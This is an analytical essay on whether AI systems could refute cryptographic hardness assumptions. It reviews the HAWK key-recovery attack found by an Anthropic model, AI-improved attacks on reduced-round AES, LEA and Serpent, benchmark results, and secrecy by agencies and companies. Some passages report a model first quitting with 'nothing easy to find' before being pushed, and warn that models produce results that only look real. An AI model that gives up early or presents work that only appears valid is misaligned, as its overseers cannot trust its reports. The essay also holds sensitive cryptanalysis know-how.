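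Selection makes the record look better than it is. NIST moved SIKE into the fourth round of its competition a few weeks before SIKE was broken. As Bernstein points out, any process that discards broken systems has a perfect record at the moment of selection. The famous old systems are also the survivors of a larger group. If a hundred breakable systems each had a 5% chance of being broken every year, about ten would remain unbroken after 45 years. The Bayesian calculation already allows for such lucky survivors, but it would be a mistake to choose its starting probability by looking only at systems that lasted.

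A problem can also become easier gradually. By 2005, researchers could break the 200-digit RSA keys that Rivest and colleagues recommended in the 1970s, although factoring still has no known polynomial-time algorithm. Bernstein's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) describes a similar gradual loss of security in lattice cryptography. A 2010 paper estimated that breaking one 256-dimensional system would take about 2¹⁵⁰ operations. Many later papers each lowered such estimates by a few bits, and designers moved to much larger dimensions.

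### How many people were looking

Fewer people have attacked these problems than their fame suggests. Fermat and Legendre worked on factoring, but they had no computers and no reason to care how running time grows as numbers reach 600 digits. Matthew Green argues in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that too few people have analysed even RSA for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain undiscovered. He is more worried about cryptography based on lattices and codes.

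The number of people who read or build on a system is a poor guide to how many have attacked it. Craig Gentry's 2009 system for computing on encrypted data has more than 14,000 citations. Bernstein notes that a quantum computer could break the system in polynomial time if the system uses the standard choice of ring, and that far fewer people have heard of this attack than of the system.

Competitions attract attention but spread it over many candidates. The team behind NTRU Prime, a lattice system in NIST's competition, complained of "cryptanalytic overload" in *Risks of lattice KEMs* (2021). The team had an interest in criticising its rivals, but the later case of HAWK supports its complaint. NIST advanced HAWK to a third round in May 2026 because of its strong performance, while asking for more analysis of its assumptions, according to a NIST report quoted in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026).

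HAWK had already been through two years of expert review when Anthropic's model found the attack. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that this took the model about 60 hours and $100,000. The person supervising it was not an expert in lattice cryptography. Green stresses that the attack combined well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The SIKE attack also relied on an existing theorem, which Ernst Kani published in 1997. In both cases, the earlier failures showed mainly that nobody had combined the available tools.

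Attackers also work on what is most likely to be rewarded. NIST's minimum standard required any attack to take at least about 2¹²⁸ operations on an ordinary computer or 2⁶⁴ on a quantum one. For nearly all submissions, the best known attacks were closer to the first limit, so improving ordinary attacks was the easier way to break a system. None of the 33 breaks Bernstein counted was a specifically quantum attack. He suggests the rules may have discouraged people from looking for one, but such attacks may also be very hard to find or not exist. Anthropic's quantum algorithm for structured lattices is impractical, but it shows that there were still quantum algorithms to find.

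### Attacks kept secret

Intelligence agencies have made major discoveries in cryptography and kept them secret for decades. James Ellis, at the British agency GCHQ, worked out around 1970 that public-key encryption was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a version of RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found the Diffie–Hellman exchange soon afterwards. GCHQ did not reveal their work until 1997.

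Agencies have also hidden ways of breaking ciphers. Differential cryptanalysis follows how a chosen difference between two messages changes as a cipher scrambles them. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method around 1990. IBM's designers already knew about it in 1974, while working on DES, the US standard cipher before AES. They strengthened DES against it and, at the NSA's request, kept the method secret. The NSA probably also had a secret attack on the hash function SHA-0, which it proposed in 1993 and changed two years later without explanation. About a decade after the change, as Koblitz and Menezes recount, outside researchers found fast attacks on the original that did not work on the new version.

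To add secrecy to the Bayesian example, suppose that public researchers and secret agencies each have a 2.5% chance per year of finding an attack, if one exists. After 45 years without a publication, the probability that an attack exists is about 24%, compared with 9% when every discoverer publishes. The probability that an agency already has one is about 16%.

A change in NSA policy in August 2015 made some people suspect that this had happened with elliptic curves. The agency announced a move to post-quantum cryptography, dropped the 256-bit curve P-256 from its approved list, and told vendors who had not yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much on them. One theory that Koblitz and Menezes examined was that the NSA had an attack that took about n^(1/3) steps in a group of n points, as in the rumour of December 2026. That would explain why it kept P-384. A general wish for more security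 does not explain why the agency dropped P-256, because it still accepted 3072-bit RSA, which provides only about 128 bits of security.

Koblitz and Menezes gave several reasons to doubt that the NSA could break elliptic curves:

- The documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 contained no evidence that it was ahead of outside researchers.
- It had promoted elliptic curves for two decades, which would have been reckless if it knew of a weakness that Russia or China could also find.
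- If it had found a general attack in the early 1990s, someone outside would probably have found it by 2015.

They suggested that the agency may simply have wanted to distance itself from elliptic curves, because the Snowden leaks had destroyed trust in its advice about them.

The third reason repeats the inductive argument, which is much weaker now that AI companies have found a weakness, reportedly in elliptic curves, that public researchers had missed. The other two reasons don't rule out a discovery shortly before 2015, and an agency that had just found a weakness might well stop promoting the system.

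Wang revived the suspicion in December 2026 and reported that Menezes now shares it. He argues that the NSA would still accept P-384 as a temporary choice only if it had understood the attack for years and knew the attack would not extend to larger curves. He also thinks a known weakness would explain why the agency opposed combining lattice systems with elliptic curves. But the AI companies could have told the agency how their attack scales, and P-384 was already in the agency's standing guidance. The evidence is circumstantial, and nobody has produced a document or witness to confirm the theory.

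AI companies are now a second source of secrecy, since Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods. A company's silence is not evidence that a problem is hard if the company would not publish a success or has stopped looking, as OpenAI reportedly has for problems such as factoring.

### How to count a failed AI attack

A failed attack is stronger evidence that a system is secure when the attacker would probably have succeeded if a break were possible. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) measured how often AI models succeed by giving five of them 49 systems with known practical breaks. The weakest model broke 32 and the strongest, Claude Mythos 5, broke 42.

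If the strongest model had the same 42-in-49 chance of finding an unknown attack, one failure would reduce the probability that an attack exists from 50% to 12.5%. With the weakest model, it would fall only to about 26%. Both figures are probably too low, because people had already found every break in the test and the models may have read about some of them. Attacks that nobody has found are likely to be harder to find.

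The same benchmark included 142 systems with no known practical break, some of which had received little attention. The models broke between 6 and 12 of them at full strength. Some of these attacks exploited vague specifications, but two models independently found a design flaw in the cipher SpoC that let them recover its full 128-bit key.

A model may also fail because it gives up. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve the attacks on weakened versions of AES, it stopped and reported that there was "nothing easy to find". After a few messages urging it to look for new ideas, it found an attack on a seven-round version (the full cipher has at least ten) that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. During the work on HAWK, one copy of the model rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. In either case, someone who saw only the first attempt would have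 recorded a failure.

For this reason, a report that a model found no breaks is weak evidence unless it includes the details that CIRG requested from AI companies, including which systems the model failed to break and how much effort went into each. It would also help to know whether the same setup finds breaks that are missing from the model's training data. Repeated failures by one model should count for less than failures by different models or people, since every copy of that model may have the same blind spot.

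Well-documented failed attacks could be better evidence of security than a system's age. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the agency's advice because the post-quantum algorithms are relatively new. In the 5% example, a system that has survived for ten years has a 37% chance of having an undiscovered attack, compared with 9% for one that has survived for 45. But one more year without a break at the hundredfold rate would reduce the younger system's probability to about 0.4%.

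Valsorda applies similar reasoning to the lattice standards. Anthropic's purely theoretical attack gives him confidence in them, because he takes it to show that the companies are examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that this is the best they have found. How much confidence it justifies depends on how hard they looked, which they have not yet disclosed.

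## Could a superhuman mathematician refute an assumption?

The argument that a mathematician far better than any human could break today's cryptography has four premises:

1. Some hardness assumption in use is false.
2. It has a refutation that someone could find with a feasible amount of searching.
3. A superhuman mathematician would find it before users move to another system.
4. The resulting attack would run at the key sizes in use.

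Each premise matters only if the earlier ones hold, so their probabilities multiply. If someone gives the four premises probabilities of 80%, 70%, 50% and 50% for one particular assumption, the chance that all four hold is 14%. If five unrelated assumptions each had a 14% chance of being refuted this way, the chance of losing at least one would be about 53%. These numbers are invented, and real assumptions are related, since one idea can weaken several of them. But a person can consistently doubt that the RSA assumption will be refuted and still expect that at least one assumption will be.

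### Whether an attack exists

Even a superhuman mathematician cannot find an algorithm that does not exist. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no ruler-and-compass construction trisects every angle, so no mathematician can find one. Likewise, if factoring takes more than polynomial time, every search for a polynomial-time algorithm will fail.

The first premise is easier to defend if "assumption" means an estimate for a particular key size, such as 128 bits of security for a 256-bit curve, because people have often had to lower such estimates. Claims that a problem has no efficient algorithm have failed less often.

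AI Frontiers makes the boldest case for the premise, suggesting that any mathematical structure clean enough to let strangers agree on a secret may also be clean enough for an eavesdropper to exploit. That would put us in Minicrypt, the world without public-key encryption. The failures of SIKE and the knapsack ciphers are weak evidence for this idea because each system had its own flaw. A general attack would also have to work on public-key systems that nobody has invented yet.

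Secret-key ciphers and hash functions seem safer than public-key systems. *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) quotes Ian Cassels's description of cryptography as "a mixture of mathematics and muddle", in which the muddle stops attackers from using the mathematics. By this measure, RSA and elliptic curves are the most exposed. Lattices also have a lot of structure, and Cook sees no reason why they should be immune to new mathematical discoveries. The cipher AES and the hash function SHA-256 are mostly muddle. AI Frontiers quotes a passage in which Schneier imagined aliens with enough mathematics to break all public-key systems, but found the same future "unimaginable" for secret-key ones.

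### Whether anyone could find it

An attack can exist and still be infeasible to find. There are more 257-bit strings than SHA-256 has outputs, so at least two of them must have the same hash. A short program that prints such a pair therefore exists, but the best known way to find a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. The second premise holds only if a refutation comes with clues that could lead a searcher to it.

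The best argument that searchers can follow one is that attacks are easy to test. A program can generate thousands of small RSA keys with known factors, run a proposed attack on them and measure how its running time grows. Going from 60-bit to 80-bit keys multiplies the time for trial division by about 1,000, but would multiply the time for an n³ algorithm by only 2.4. AI Frontiers points out that companies can use these clear signals of success to train models by reinforcement learning. They can also weaken a cipher until current models can just about break it, then strengthen it for the next generation.

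This kind of testing favours attacks that work at practical sizes. It would have missed the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because the algorithm used in the refutation is no better than exhaustive search on any formula that fits in a computer. It can also reward tricks that work only on small keys.

Cook makes a different objection. He argues that an attack requires a new idea, while proving a widely believed conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis only confirms an old one. He thinks finding new ideas for attacks takes more creativity than settling conjectures.

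### The attack on HAWK

The best-documented case of an AI system finding a new idea of this kind involves HAWK, the only lattice scheme to reach the third round of NIST's competition for additional signature schemes.

The signer's secret key is a 2 × 2 table B of polynomials. Her public key Q gives the squared lengths of the two columns and their inner product. With whole numbers in place of polynomials, she might choose the columns (2, 1) and (1, 1) and publish 5, 2 and 3. A forger needs any two columns that give the same values, such as (1, 2) and (1, 1). In HAWK each entry is a polynomial with n coefficients, where n is 512 or 1,024 in the versions meant for use and 256 in a small challenge version.

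Geometrically, Q describes an ordinary square grid in 2n dimensions, and the forger has to find its axes. Léo Ducas showed in 2023 how to do this by solving shortest vector problems in about half as many dimensions, which is about n for HAWK. This is no better than the attacks the designers had already allowed for. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) then showed that a forger who knew a suitable hidden symmetry of the grid could halve the bits of security, but nobody knew whether a forger could find one.

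Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a way. Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe the attack, which works roughly as follows:

1. Let B′ be the secret table with −x in place of x. This replacement preserves sums and products because n is even, so (−x)ⁿ = xⁿ. The attacker doesn't know B or B′, but she can make the same replacement in Q.
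2. Let V be the table that turns B into B′ when B is multiplied by it. Its entries satisfy linear equations that she can write down from the two versions of Q. The whole-number solutions form a lattice with only n dimensions, and V is one of its shortest vectors.
3. This lattice is also a disguised grid, except that some axes are √2 times as long as the others. Ducas's method finds its n + 2 shortest vectors by solving problems in n/2 + 1 dimensions. A simple test modulo 2 picks out V and −V.
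4. V reveals the missing symmetry, and the method of van Gent and Pulles uses it to produce a key that signs as well as the original.

Earlier work on related problems had replaced x with 1/x instead. For HAWK, that symmetry leads to a larger lattice, with 3n/2 dimensions.

| Version | Dimension of the hardest step, before and after | Estimated operations, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 211, 129 | 2⁶⁴, 2³⁸ |
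| HAWK-512 | 452, 257 | 2¹⁵⁰, 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 940, 513 | 2²⁸⁸, 2¹⁸² |

Anthropic describes this as cutting the key strength in half, which is roughly true of the dimension, but the estimated bits of security fall by between 28% and 41%. The Hacker News reports that recovering a HAWK-256 key is expected to take about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

Several copies of the model worked together to find and check the attack, which took 60 hours. They had access to published papers and mathematical software. The person supervising them mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas.

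Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. Qtonic Quantum (2026) reports that a cryptographer confirmed the attack within about five hours, and that the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) dates the withdrawal to 29 July. Larger keys would have restored HAWK's security but reduced its efficiency, which was its main attraction.

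The attack did not refute the general assumption behind HAWK. As Fernandez notes, it exploits the algebraic structure of HAWK's lattices and does not solve the general problem of finding a hidden rotation. It doesn't work on Falcon, a related signature scheme, and would fail for rings based on powers of an odd prime.

An attack on HAWK is less surprising than an equally large improvement in factoring would be. NIST had warned in May of HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" (quoted in pqc-forum's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, 2026). Its security proof originally used an assumption made for the scheme. Other researchers broke that assumption in 2024, and the designers then amended the definition. Goldwasser and Kalai had warned against this kind of assumption in 2015.

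### AES and other secret-key ciphers

Before 2026, most AI work on ciphers trained neural networks on samples of encrypted data. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* distinguishes this approach from asking a language model to analyse the algorithm. Examples include a 2019 attack on the cipher SPECK and attacks on the learning with errors problem from 2022. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, notes that Meta's attacks of this kind have improved for several years but still work only on simplified versions of the problem.

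Language models have made larger gains, though mostly on weakened ciphers. Researchers study versions of AES with fewer rounds to see how much security margin remains. The best attack on seven rounds compares a fingerprint of partly decrypted data with a large table computed in advance. One stage required the attacker to try all 256 values of an unknown byte. Claude Mythos Preview designed a fingerprint that doesn't depend on that byte, so the attacker doesn't need to guess it. Similarly, adding an unknown constant to every number in a list doesn't change the differences between the numbers.

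The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the attack is 200 to 800 times faster overall, depending on how one counts. It still needs about 2⁸⁹ operations and the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages that the attacker chooses. At a billion encryptions per second, collecting those would take more than a quadrillion years. Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, calls the attack a modest improvement on one from 2013.

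The result on LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, is more striking. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ operations. Anthropic reports that its model's attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. The model also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent. AI can therefore improve attacks on ciphers that rely on muddle, but designers can add rounds to strengthen them with little extra computation.

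These results also show that automated search can find an attack faster than people can check it. Anyone can check the HAWK and LEA attacks by running them on random keys, but the AES attack is infeasible to run, so two researchers spent nearly a month checking a method that the model had found in a week. Green warns that models are even better at producing results that only look real.

### Whether AI refutes more readily than it proves

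AI's recent results do not suggest that it is much better at finding counterexamples than at proving theorems. Such an advantage might have been a reason to expect it to refute hardness assumptions. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found almost the same share in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of 372 results (21%) were counterexamples.

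These shares also depend on how many of the conjectures were false. A perfect mathematician given a hundred conjectures, twenty of them false, would find counterexamples to 20% of them even with no preference for refutation.

The figures are an even poorer guide to hardness assumptions, because refuting one is so much easier than proving it. Still, AI has produced results in both directions, proving VP ≠ VNP and refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis within six weeks of each other.

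According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the October release reported results on about 9% of them. Only 63% of those results were full solutions. Each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing power. A company could afford to repeat such a search many times on a problem as valuable as factoring, although there is no reason to expect the same success rate.

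### Whether attackers would find it in time

AI Frontiers cites a NIST estimate that replacing a cryptographic algorithm takes 10 to 20 years, while finding the HAWK attack took less than three days of computing. The research community is small. The main archive for cryptography papers received about 2,300 submissions in 2025, and perhaps a few hundred people work on any one branch of post-quantum cryptography. AI models can try many more leads than these researchers can, including tedious ones.

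Changing systems won't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded, because the eavesdropper can read them once an attack on the old system appears. The new system also relies on a new assumption, which the same mathematician can attack next. AI Frontiers argues that if attacks on individual systems come often enough, public-key encryption could become unusable even though secure systems exist.

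But defenders have the same tools and are already responding. HAWK's designers withdrew it before anyone depended on it. Green thinks this is about the best time for AI to become good at attacking ciphers, because the internet is already replacing RSA and elliptic curves. Systems that survive the new scrutiny will deserve more confidence than their predecessors did.

Companies can also choose not to look for ways to refute these assumptions. OpenAI's reported instruction to stop using AI on problems that might break encryption also covered lattice problems and Boolean satisfiability. According to the report, which int08h quotes, Mark Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". His instruction gives defenders more time only if other companies and governments hold back too, and it may leave some weaknesses for less careful people to find first.

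A company that finds an attack may not announce it. Birch and Cook both noticed that cryptography was missing from the mathematics that AI companies had published by October and November. Birch asked why anyone able to break an important protocol would tell the public. Cook was less suspicious and gave his point about new ideas as a reason to doubt that the companies had broken anything. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed a week later that they were withholding weaknesses, so the absence of cryptography had been a sign of unpublished findings.

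Slashdot's *Anthropic AI Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms* reports that Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, questioned in July whether anyone should feel comfortable about strong encryption two years from then. The companies' statement came less than five months later.

### Whether it would run on real keys

The computer scientist Ben Recht is the sharpest critic of the claim that AI threatens deployed cryptography. In *Cryptopocalypse*, Recht (2026) calls Anthropic's quantum attack on structured lattices "a total nothing result". The attack needs far more operations than any machine could perform, as well as a quantum computer, and in his view nobody has built a useful one. People still use RSA, even though Shor published a much faster quantum attack on it 32 years ago. Recht also accuses Anthropic and Aaronson of causing needless panic with rumours.

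Aaronson accepts most of the facts in this criticism. In his post on the lattice result, he says it poses no imminent danger because it needs a quantum computer, its constants are huge, and users generally combine the affected systems with older ones. He draws a different conclusion because constants "very often are improved", and because extra structure in a lattice gives a clever algorithm more to exploit.

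Recht is right about the lattice attack at today's key sizes. But he treated it as the only basis for the rumours, and he was writing on 1 December, a day before the NSA's advisory. Aaronson had said that he couldn't dismiss the other rumours or trace their source. Later events support Aaronson's caution more than Recht's dismissal.

The table shows how far each of the main cases from 2026 supports the four premises.

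| Case | Was an assumption false? | Did someone find the attack? | Were people using the system? | Does it run at the sizes in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | security estimate only | yes | no | no, only on the challenge version |
| Seven-round AES | no | yes | only the full cipher | no |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | yes | yes | no cipher depended on it | no |
| Classic McEliece | yes, about disguised codes | yes | to a limited extent | nobody has run it |
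| Structured lattices | yes, for quantum attackers | yes | yes, widely | no |
| Elliptic curves | security estimate, reportedly | yes, reportedly | yes, almost everywhere | unknown |

Premise 2 has the best support, since AI found or helped to find an attack in every row. Humans led the McEliece work, but AI Frontiers notes that they acknowledged AI assistance with their proof. Premise 4 has the least support. Only the elliptic-curve weakness might satisfy all four premises, and the public evidence for it is still indirect. Even the rumoured elliptic-curve attack would not refute the assumption in the form theorists use.

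### If the assumption turned out to be true

A superhuman mathematician might instead prove that an assumption holds. A proof that some public-key system is secure would give users a system they could switch to permanently, which would end the race in premise 3. Such a proof would also imply P ≠ NP, which AI has not proved.

Such a proof might not show that real keys are secure. Suppose someone proved a lower bound for factoring with the same form as Anthropic's bound for the permanent, 2^((log₂ n)^(4/3)), taking the unknown constant as 1. This grows faster than any polynomial, so it would prove that factoring is hard in the theorists' sense. But for a 2048-bit number, it guarantees only that factoring takes at least about 2²⁴ operations, which a laptop can do in under a second. Users would need a proof that covers randomly chosen keys and gives explicit numbers, such as at least 2¹²⁸ operations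 for a 2048-bit key.

More limited results seem easier to prove. A mathematician could show that breaking RSA is as hard as factoring, or that no attack of a certain kind can beat the best known one, as Shoup did for attacks that ignore the coordinates of points on a curve. AI could also help design better systems, as both Anthropic and Green hope. This looks easier for secret-key ciphers, where a designer can add rounds, than for public-key systems, where the designer has to find a new structure that the same mathematician can't exploit.
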